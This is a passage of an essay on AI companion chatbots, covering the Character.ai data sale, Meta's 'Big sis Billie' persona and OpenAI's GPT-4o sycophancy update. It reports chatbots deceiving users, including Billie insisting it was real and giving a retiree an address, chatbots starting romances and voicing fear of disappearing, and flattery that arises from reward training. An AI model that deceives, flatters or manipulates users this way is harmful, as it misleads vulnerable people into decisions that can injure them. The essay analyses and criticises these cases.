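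Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they expected of any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, counts nine conditions. As Bot Mutiny summarizes them, the states wanted age checks that did not rely on self-declared birthdates, restrictions on open-ended chat for minors, crisis safeguards and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also wanted to give every user a chance to delete their information before a sale and to bar the buyer from training models on chats beyond what "consumers and parents validly consented" to. They noted that the company's ban on under-18 chat was voluntary, so a buyer could reverse it.

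On 5 November the company filed a standard contract for bidders for the rest of the business. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that it contained none of the nine conditions. Nine days later the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's liabilities.

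*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that Character Technologies and the buyer signed on 16 November. Character Technologies made promises to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that date. The contract also required a court order that would transfer the chats without further consent and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations.

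In late November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company reveal who was behind the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official overseeing the case, had already appointed a privacy ombudsman on 18 November to advise the court.

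Smirks and Pangs won the platform, the brand and the AI models at auction on 1 December. The company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which describes the winning bid as "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". Some reports give the price as $24.7 million, which is the cash part of the bid, as The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) explains. The non-cash part, worth $7 million or more, may consist partly of liabilities that the buyer takes on, as in the opening offer. Disney's $20 million is separate from both figures.

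The company also announced that it would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18 users to the buyer. This was a real concession, since the states had objected most to the sale of children's chats. By 5 December the court had not approved either sale, but it had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

### Whether consent can pass to a buyer

People consent to share information with a particular recipient for a particular purpose. When a doctor retires, patients can expect the successor to receive their files, because the successor needs them to continue treatment and owes the same confidentiality. The patients' original consent does not cover selling the files to an advertising agency.

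Character Technologies says that the buyer will keep the platform running and that users need their chats and characters to move with it. This is a strong argument in the case of users who are attached to their characters. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and the service would have closed without a buyer willing to run it. Many users would surely prefer a new owner to losing their companion, and creditors would also get more money.

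However, whoever takes over a medical practice inherits its duties along with its files. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, Duncan (2026) sets out the states' complaint that the buyer would not have to honor requests to delete data and could sell the chats again. In its announcement, the company describes the buyer as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the service. If so, the buyer would lose little by accepting those standards as a term of the court's order. A company can sell only the permission it has, so if Mara allowed it to use her messages to answer her, no buyer can acquire broader permission from it.

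The extent of users' consent is disputed. US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data only if the privacy policy in force on the day of the filing prohibits passing it to outsiders. The company argues that its policy allowed a transfer, and the anoni.net community found an August 2025 version under which the company "may disclose certain information" in a sale of its assets. The US Trustee called the policy "opaque" and noted that the company had updated it in July 2026, while already looking for a buyer. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, quotes another line of the policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

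A 16-year-old could hardly be expected to reconcile the two statements, though a lawyer can, because selling a business is not quite the same as selling data. Jones reports that when consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it told them that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". An operator should not be able to rely on a clause in its privacy policy when its own product tells people the opposite as they decide what to reveal.

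The legal rule also gives companies a bad incentive. A company that promises never to transfer data faces restrictions in bankruptcy, while one that vaguely reserves the right to do so may avoid them. A better rule would depend on what users could reasonably have expected, and would be stricter for intimate material. Constantin reports that the chats include talk of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and that the sale would also transfer users' IP addresses and the risk scores the company gave to flagged users.

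Consent could reasonably pass to a buyer who runs the same service under the same limits, provided that users hear about the sale in time to delete their data. That works for people who still use the app, but someone who talked to a "therapist" character for three weeks in 2023 and never came back gains nothing from the transfer and may not see the notice. The company should therefore delete chats from dormant accounts unless the user asks to keep them. Deleting them would also test the claim that the buyer only wants to operate the platform, because abandoned conversations are of little use for that. If leaving them out would greatly reduce the price, the buyer must be paying partly for the data.

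Excluding minors is harder than the company's announcement suggests, because the company must first identify them. About 19.5 million US accounts have no declared age under 18. If one in fifty of these belonged to a child the company had failed to identify, the sale would include the chats of 390,000 children. The company also did not specify in its announcement how it would treat users who have since turned 18, such as a girl who was 14 in early 2023 and may be an adult by now. The exclusion should depend on her age when she wrote the messages, because she lacked the capacity to consent at that time.

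The AI models will go to the buyer even if the children's accounts do not. Jones points out that models can retain personal information from their training data, and that deleting a conversation does not remove it from a model. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission required the company behind WeightWatchers to destroy any models it had built with data collected from children under 13 through the weight-loss app Kurbo. The states have asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from this sale. Destroying every affected model might close the service for adults, so the court would need to know which models were trained on which chats. Character Technologies has told the buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. The ombudsman could check those records before the sale closes.

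## Meta's chatbot personas and users with impaired judgement

Thongbue Wongbandue was 76, so age checks would not have protected him. In March 2025 he left his home in New Jersey to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona he had met on Facebook Messenger and took to be a real woman. He fell on the way and died three days later. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had created the persona. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the events from the chat transcript and interviews with the family in a Reuters article, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

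### A thousand words on Messenger

Wongbandue worked as a chef until he had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family says he never regained the focus to cook, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighborhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the earliest appointment was three months away. Outside the family, his social life was mostly on Facebook, where he stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand.

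Meta introduced Billie in 2023 as an older sister who gives advice, with the face of the television star Kendall Jenner. The company dropped its celebrity characters within a year but kept a version of Billie, with a different face, on Messenger.

The exchange was about a thousand words long. It began when Wongbandue typed the letter T, apparently by accident. The chatbot started flirting, though he never asked for romantic role-play. He called it his sister and suggested a visit, and it asked whether he was hinting at something more than a "sisterly sleepover". He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked it. When it said it had feelings beyond sisterly love, he suggested that they wait and see, and meet first. The chatbot offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He said he could visit instead, then asked several times whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL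 and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

His family spent the day of the trip trying to stop him. Linda argued with him, put their daughter Julie on the phone, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. The police said they could not keep him at home, but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He left in the dark with a suitcase and fell near a parking lot while hurrying to catch a train.

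Meta declined to comment on his death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real. It did say that Billie "does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", but he had not been misled about that. Four months after he died, Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. The persona's Instagram account later went offline, as The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* notes.

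### What Meta's rules allowed

Reuters had also obtained Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the agency's second report, says that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. The standards permitted "romantic or sensual" conversation with children, though not descriptions of children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let chatbots give false information, such as telling a person with advanced colon cancer that doctors typically treat it with healing crystals.

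Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on romance with children, Meta removed them, called them errors, and admitted it had enforced its policies inconsistently. At that point it had not changed the rules allowing false information or romantic role-play with adults, and it would not release the revised document.

The standards placed no limit on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet, though in Meta's defense, they set out what staff should tolerate and state that permitted replies are not necessarily desirable. The omission is hard to attribute to inattention to detail, since the same document suggests answering a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with one of her holding an enormous fish. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected an emphasis on engagement. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg,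 Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

### A label the persona contradicted

Text at the top of Wongbandue's chat with Billie disclosed that AI generated the messages and that some might be "inaccurate or inappropriate", but Billie's first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed beneath Billie's name in small type, next to a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

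To benefit from that notice, he would have had to read it, understand it, remember it, and trust it over Billie, which told him the opposite when he asked. His question suggests that he had doubts. A truthful answer would probably have helped him more than any label, because he was asking for the information and was ready to use it. Julie Wongbandue told Horwitz that he would probably not have believed someone was waiting for him if Billie had not claimed to be real.

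The label might not have worked for a healthy person either. Linda, a retired nurse, answered "It's a what?" when her daughter Julie looked at the messages and told her that Billie was an AI.

*Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) collects nine responses to the case. Livia Garofalo, a researcher at Data & Society, wants frequent and firm reminders that a chatbot is not real. Robert Mahari of Stanford doubts that disclosure will help much, because most users already know they are talking to a machine, and the companion may contradict the notice for those who don't. Both are partly right, since reminders would help someone who forgets, but only if the persona does not then deny them. Some laws now require such reminders, but the operator also controls the persona's replies, so it can do more than repeat a warning.

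### How doctors judge capacity

Doctors have a more exact test of whether someone can consent, which Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out in *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment* (1988). The patient must be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to their own situation, reason with it by comparing the options, and communicate a reasonably stable choice.

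People can pass one part of a capacity test and fail another. In 1978, Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman in Tennessee, refused to have her gangrenous feet amputated. She could discuss her life sensibly and express a choice, but she did not appreciate her own condition and insisted that her feet were just dirty. As with children, capacity depends on the decision being made, and an unwise choice is not enough to show incapacity.

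Nobody assessed Wongbandue in this way, so any judgment about him relies on the transcript and his family's account. His choice was clear and stable, since he held to it for a whole day despite his family's objections. His understanding was poor, but partly because the chatbot had falsely told him it was a real person. A doctor who misinformed a patient about an operation could hardly blame dementia for the patient's failure to understand it.

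His impairment probably mattered most for appreciation. Even if he knew that computers can write messages, he had to see that a computer was writing Billie's, and that he might not manage New York at night when he had got lost near home. He could still reason to some extent. He suggested slowing down, asked whether Billie was real, and concluded from the answer that he could visit, which follows well enough if someone really is waiting. But he seems not to have weighed Linda's objection that he no longer knew anyone in the city.

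He may well have been able to decide to chat with a friendly character if someone had explained what it was. Deciding to make the trip required greater mental capacity because the trip was riskier. He also had not agreed to the romance, since Billie introduced it and he asked to wait. A healthy user told the same lie would not have given informed consent either.

English law requires people to take all practicable steps to help someone make a decision before treating them as unable to make it. In a chat, that could mean short sentences, a plain answer about what the chatbot is, and a suggestion to talk to family before traveling. Billie's replies instead undermined the user's remaining ability to decide.

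### Chatbots that message first

Wongbandue sent the chatbot the first message, a single letter. By contrast, in July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked documents about Project Omni, in which Meta was training customizable chatbots to send users unprompted follow-ups. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reproduces a sample message from a persona called "The Maestro of Movie Magic", which wishes the user a harmonious day and asks about new favorite soundtracks.

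According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the documents describe the purpose of these messages as providing value to users and ultimately improving "re-engagement and user retention". TechCentral.ie (2025) adds that Meta did not design the feature as a remedy for loneliness. Particle News' *Meta tests proactive follow-up messages in AI Studio chatbots* reports that, in the test, a chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started and only if the user had sent at least five messages. It could not write again if the user ignored the first follow-up.

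These limits would spare most people a nuisance, but they do little for someone like Wongbandue. He sent more than five messages, though there is no evidence that Omni ever contacted him. A lonely or confused person may answer every message, in which case the rule about ignored messages would never stop the contact. An unprompted message suggests that somebody has been thinking of the recipient, and it arrives in the same inbox as messages from friends. Someone who sends five messages is interested in that conversation but may not want the chatbot to start another. Some users, such as people practicing Spanish, might welcome follow-ups, so Meta could ask users whether they want them and remind them from time to time that they can stop them.

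### When a rare harm becomes certain

Mahari points out that liability is difficult when the harm comes from something the user goes on to do, such as traveling to meet a companion. But a company can foresee a kind of accident without knowing whom it will happen to, even though no one at Meta could have predicted that this man would fall in that parking lot.

Suppose that one user in 1,000 has an impairment that makes it hard to hold on to the fact that a persona is artificial. The persona convinces one in 20 of them that it is real and wants to meet. One in 50 of those sets out, and one in 25 of those dies on the way. All these rates are invented. Multiplied together, they give each user a chance p of one in 25 million per year. With n users whose risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is:

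P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Users | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 10 million | 0.4 | 33% |
| 100 million | 4 | 98% |
| 1 billion | 40 | Practically 100% |

The small operator could run the same persona for a century and probably never hear of a death. The largest operator would have a death about every nine days, so its managers can't call each one a freak accident, even though the family would experience it that way.

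Testing before launch would easily reveal the behavior that leads to a death, although the death itself, which happens to one user in 25 million, would not show up. A tester only has to ask the persona whether it is real. Meta evidently could run such tests. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Meta's own tests found chatbots breaking content policies up to 67% of the time. Those tests were reportedly of an unreleased product, so the figure does not describe what users encountered.

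Contract workers who review some of Meta's real user chats to improve its AI told Business Insider that people share names, phone numbers and other private details, Fortune (2025) reported. This practice raises privacy concerns, but if strangers may read chats to improve the product, software could at least detect when a man says he has had a stroke and is confused. The persona could then stop flirting and speak plainly.

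A large user base multiplies a chatbot's benefits as well as its harms, so scale alone does not prove that Meta did wrong. Cars and stairs also kill people every year. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a company is negligent if the burden of a precaution it failed to take was less than the probability of the harm times its size. US regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the four deaths among 100 million users come to 40 cents per user per year, and the figure is the same for a billion users if deaths rise in proportion. The precaution is therefore worth taking if it reduces the average user's enjoyment by less than 40 cents' worth a year. Some people would object to weighing a death against small pleasures at all, but even on Hand's terms, fake invitations to Manhattan seem unlikely to be worth that much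 to users.

### Inquiries that concentrated on children

The political response dealt mainly with minors. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta's chatbots the day after the Reuters reports. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission questioned seven companies, including Meta, about companion chatbots and young people.

The most important ruling came from New Mexico, which sued Meta in 2023 over child safety on its platforms. In November 2025 the state won access to chatbot records for the case, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). A jury imposed $375 million in penalties the following March. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to prohibit romantic or sexualized chatbot interactions with users under 18. He observed that Meta had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety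 tools, and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. The same criticism would apply if the users were confused adults.

PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the order protects only children in New Mexico and that Meta has said it will appeal. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with 51 other attorneys general, subject to court approval. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) quotes New Mexico's attorney general regretting that the deal does not ban romantic chatbots for minors. In *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, Whitford and Miller (2026) expect states to target chatbots next.

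Mahari had worried that policymakers would rely on age limits and leave adults with few safeguards, and so far these cases support that concern. But part of Biedscheid's reasoning could help an impaired adult. Meta had argued that many things harm teenagers' mental health in New Mexico. In response, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court* (2026) cites the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which a defendant "must take the plaintiff as he finds him". If you carelessly knock over someone with brittle bones, you are liable for the fracture even though most people would only have been bruised. The rule applies only once someone has done wrong, so it would not make Meta liable merely for talking to a man who had had a stroke, but it would make it harder for Meta to argue that a healthy user would not have been harmed.

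### Designing for the most vulnerable

Companies could reply that designing every persona for the most confused possible user would deny everyone else what they want. Adults enjoy flirtation and fiction, and a character that keeps saying it is software is tiresome. This is a good argument against banning romantic companions, and against excluding people with dementia, some of whom may enjoy a harmless flirtation. To exclude them, an operator would also have to identify them, presumably by demanding medical information or inferring it from their spelling. Linda Wongbandue did not want a ban either. She could see a use for companions among people her age with depression, but asked what right Meta had to put "this romantic thing" in social media.

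Mahari suggests a short training course, run by a neutral party, for people who want to unlock romantic features. The operator would learn more from this than from a ticked box, but like any one-time check, it would miss people who become impaired afterward. Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology stresses this risk. Rules for the persona avoid the problem because they apply to all users, impaired or not.

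A Reuters reporter found that Meta's characters routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the user firmly rebuffed them. This leaves users with impaired judgement to fend off the advances, though they are the least able to do so. The personas could instead wait for the user to bring up romance. Users who want it would lose only a few seconds, and someone who thinks he is talking to a sister would never have to turn it down.

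A persona should also never claim to be a real person when someone sincerely asks. The best objection comes from role-players, because a detective in a story may need to insist that he is human. The operator could let users set up a story in which characters stay in role, and otherwise have the persona answer truthfully. The persona will sometimes misjudge a question and spoil a scene, but this is a minor harm because the player can return to the story with the next message.

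Invitations to meet in the real world are the easiest thing for operators to give up. Characters could still invite users to fictional places, such as a ball in a castle, but users gain nothing from a door code to a real apartment where the character does not live. Banning real-world invitations would also protect people who keep believing a character is real after being told it is not. Wongbandue might have gone on believing in Billie after a plain denial, but he would not have had an address to travel to.

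## ChatGPT and users who grow attached to a general assistant

Meta designed Billie with a sisterly persona, whereas OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant for work, study and everyday questions. Some users have still come to regard ChatGPT as a partner. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens, using interviews with 13 people who have AI companions, a survey of 43, and 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members who mostly discuss ChatGPT.

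None of the 13 had set out to start a romance with an AI model. Some began with job applications or work advice, others with writing or role-play, and the conversations gradually became more personal. Several remembered the chatbot starting the romance by suddenly calling them "wife" or "husband" or calling itself their boyfriend. Some chatbots later asked for written records of the relationship or expressed a fear of disappearing, which often strengthened the bond.

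People may misremember how such a conversation developed. One interviewee thought the companion's flirting mirrored their own, which is plausible because an affectionate message makes an affectionate reply more likely. Both messages then influence later ones, so a romance can develop without the user or the company deciding to start one. The interviews also can't show how often ordinary use turns into attachment, because most interviewees had found the study through companion communities, eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent, and about half described past trauma.

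### Consent to a relationship that nobody offered

Replika lets users choose "partner" from a menu, whereas attachment to ChatGPT can develop without any such choice. Suppose Mara starts using ChatGPT for job applications. In the second week she mentions that interviews make her anxious, in the fourth she tells it about a quarrel with her sister, and by the third month she says good night to it. She never decided to make ChatGPT her confidant, although she chose to send every message. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls this change "relational drift". One participant noticed it only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

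Human friendships also begin without formal agreement, so the lack of an offer is not wrong in itself. But in a friendship the attachment is usually mutual. An operator has also watched millions of similar relationships develop, which neither friend has, so it can foresee what the user doesn't. When Mara accepted the terms of service, she wanted help with a résumé and had no particular reason to ask who could read her confessions.

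The operator should therefore ask for consent again when the use changes. It could notify Mara through the app, rather than in the chatbot's voice, that many of her recent conversations have been personal, explain what happens to them, and let her keep them out of memory and training. Some users would find this intrusive, and the operator would have to classify intimate conversations to send the notice. OpenAI already classifies some of them to look for signs of distress and attachment.

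OpenAI also had early warning. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that Replika used OpenAI's technology in 2020 and that OpenAI's staff debated whether this was safe. Some thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, had tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide. She told the reporters that some of the harm had been foreseen.

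### The update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for almost a year when OpenAI released an update that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, combining several reward signals to score each reply. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

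OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also found that stored memories of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so generally.

The standard tests mostly looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

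OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The update praised poor ideas, and OpenAI acknowledged that it also fueled anger, validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. When one user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users.

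The rollback did not solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because that would have undone improvements in math, science and coding.

### How approval produces flattery

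Training on approval can produce flattery even if nobody wants users to stay longer. Suppose Mara writes that her sister forgot her birthday and that she is never speaking to her again. One possible reply sympathizes but suggests calling the sister. Another praises Mara for cutting her off. Let q be a reply's score on the main reward signal, t its score on users' thumbs, and w the weight that engineers give to the thumbs:

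R = (1 − w)q + wt

The numbers below are invented.

| Reply | q | t | R when w = 0.2 | R when w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests calling the sister | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Praises Mara for cutting her off | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Training favors the suggestion to call when thumbs ratings count for 20% of the score, but it favors the praise when they count for 30%. The formula rewards praise because people like hearing that they are right, not because it measures how long Mara talks. A model that learns to praise people in many quarrels may become more agreeable about other subjects too.

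Removing the feedback buttons would not be enough to prevent sycophancy. Companies also commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of replies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that people making these comparisons were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

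Approval is sometimes still a better target than conversation length. Chai's reward model would have given a low score to the advice that sent Jonas to the phone, because he stopped typing. With a thumbs-up button, he could have approved of the advice before he rang Piet. But approval is a poor target when good advice is unwelcome. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which should help if Mara later regrets the quarrel, but not if she never speaks to her sister again and remains grateful for the support.

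### How far usage figures influenced the release

In its account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests measure, but explains the decision mainly by saying that users liked the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the winning version, known internally as HH, had stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going.

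Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the return rate mattered, because users also preferred the version with the higher return rate. Most likely, training for approval produced flattery as a side effect, and usage figures then helped OpenAI select a version that had a lot of it. This selection resembles Chai's best-of-N method, except that OpenAI chose between whole models rather than single replies. Choosing once from a handful of candidates has a limited effect, but OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and small preferences for whatever brings people back can add up.

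The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. We cannot tell from these cases how much harm the flattery caused, because we don't know how many similar people had crises while not using ChatGPT. But the cases show why OpenAI should have been looking for such conversations, which it was not yet doing that spring.

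### What 0.15% means

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people, roughly half the number of active users that De Freitas and colleagues reported for Replika. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share were unchanged, 1.8 million of them would show such attachment, but both the models and their users have changed since the estimate.

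To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote a guide that separates healthy use from worrying patterns, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. Its researchers then looked for the worrying patterns in a sample of conversations. The company warned that the figures could change substantially as its methods improved, and that a system for detecting something so rare will flag many people by mistake.

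Suppose that 0.10% of 800 million users, or 800,000 people, have a worrying attachment. If the system detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it flags 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 incorrectly. The total of 1.2 million matches the published share of 0.15%, even though nearly half of those flagged have no worrying attachment and the system has missed 160,000 people who do. With other error rates, the true number could be well above the estimate.

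The measure also depends on what people type in a particular week. Someone who can't get through the day without ChatGPT but only asks it about recipes and emails may show no sign of attachment. The estimate does not count everyone who uses ChatGPT for company. The Elon survey suggested that about 5% of American adult internet users had turned to a chatbot when lonely, more than 30 times OpenAI's share, though for most of them this is presumably not a problem.

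### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. At the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Many users were upset, and one student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying users.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 #Keep4o posts from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Many complained that nobody had given them a choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a small number of very active people shaped these figures. Not every companion user disliked GPT-5. One told Lee and colleagues that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

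Even users who got GPT-4o back could not be sure they were talking to it. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that it might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. A safer model may well be better for someone in crisis, but a person who has just confided something and gets a reply in a different style should at least see a notice explaining why.

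On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models offered more warmth and more control over their personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may have been several times higher, since the Times had put daily use in the hundreds of millions. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. If one user in 20 had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

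The campaign grew after the announcement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% cited the lack of an adequate replacement. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only about 2% were mainly about moving to an alternative.

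Some supporters are still trying to bring GPT-4o back. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal from October 2026 that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while keeping its data and methods secret. Users could then run the model without OpenAI having to maintain it. However, OpenAI could never recall the weights or protect a vulnerable person who used them.

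Developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API until 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave them three months' notice of the closure, although its policy normally promises at least six months for generally available models. ChatGPT users got two weeks' notice. This was better than the sudden removal in August, but people who had confided in the model for a year still got much less time than businesses that used it for routine work. A duty of continuity like the one discussed for Replika would have required more notice.

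VentureBeat reports the argument that the campaign against GPT-4o's retirement was itself evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it. This is possible, but people also protest when a town closes a good library. We can't tell from users' grief whether the model was good for them. Anyone who cites the campaign as evidence for or against GPT-4o also needs evidence about how users' lives went with and without it.

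### What companies say they train for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, states that the goal "isn't to hold your attention". The company measures success by whether people leave having done what they came for, rather than by time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This policy is better than XiaoIce's, since a short conversation can count as a success. But return visits are also a form of engagement and, like Chai's retention figures, don't distinguish users ChatGPT has helped from users who can't stop using it.

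That autumn, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people and added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. On difficult test conversations about reliance, its automated grader rated the updated GPT-5 97% compliant with the desired behavior, up from 50% for the previous version. But in the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end. In November, OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, but abandoned the plan in March 2026.

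Anthropic's written policy for its assistant, Claude, goes further. The constitution it published in January 2026 describes the behavior it wants to train. The company wants Claude to avoid flattering users or encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in their real interest, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources. Elon Musk's xAI took a different approach in July 2025, when it added Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, to its general assistant Grok. The offer is at least explicit, so a user can turn it down.

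Outsiders cannot see the reward signals used in training, so they have to judge these policies by how the chatbots behave. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory also found improvement, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Both findings suggest that OpenAI's safety work had some effect.

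Sycophancy has persisted across the industry despite companies' stated opposition to it. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The companies may well be sincere, since flattery can survive attempts to remove it, but a policy against flattery is weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond when a user describes a quarrel with her sister.

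Companies could provide better evidence that they are not aiming for engagement by disclosing which measures they used to approve each update and how often they rejected a version that brought more people back. They would not have to publish their training methods. A company that has never rejected such a version may still not be aiming for engagement, but its policy has never led it to give up any.

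### Mental health infrastructure tuned for engagement

Vecchione and colleagues argue that general assistants have become part of the mental health infrastructure, meaning people depend on them for care they can't get elsewhere, although nobody designed them or regulates them for that purpose. They interviewed 18 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. One participant could not afford therapy at $200 or even at a reduced rate. Others did not want to burden their friends. Participants valued the chatbot's patience and constant availability, but some also described dependence, and one said that its repeated questions "really made me spiral worse".

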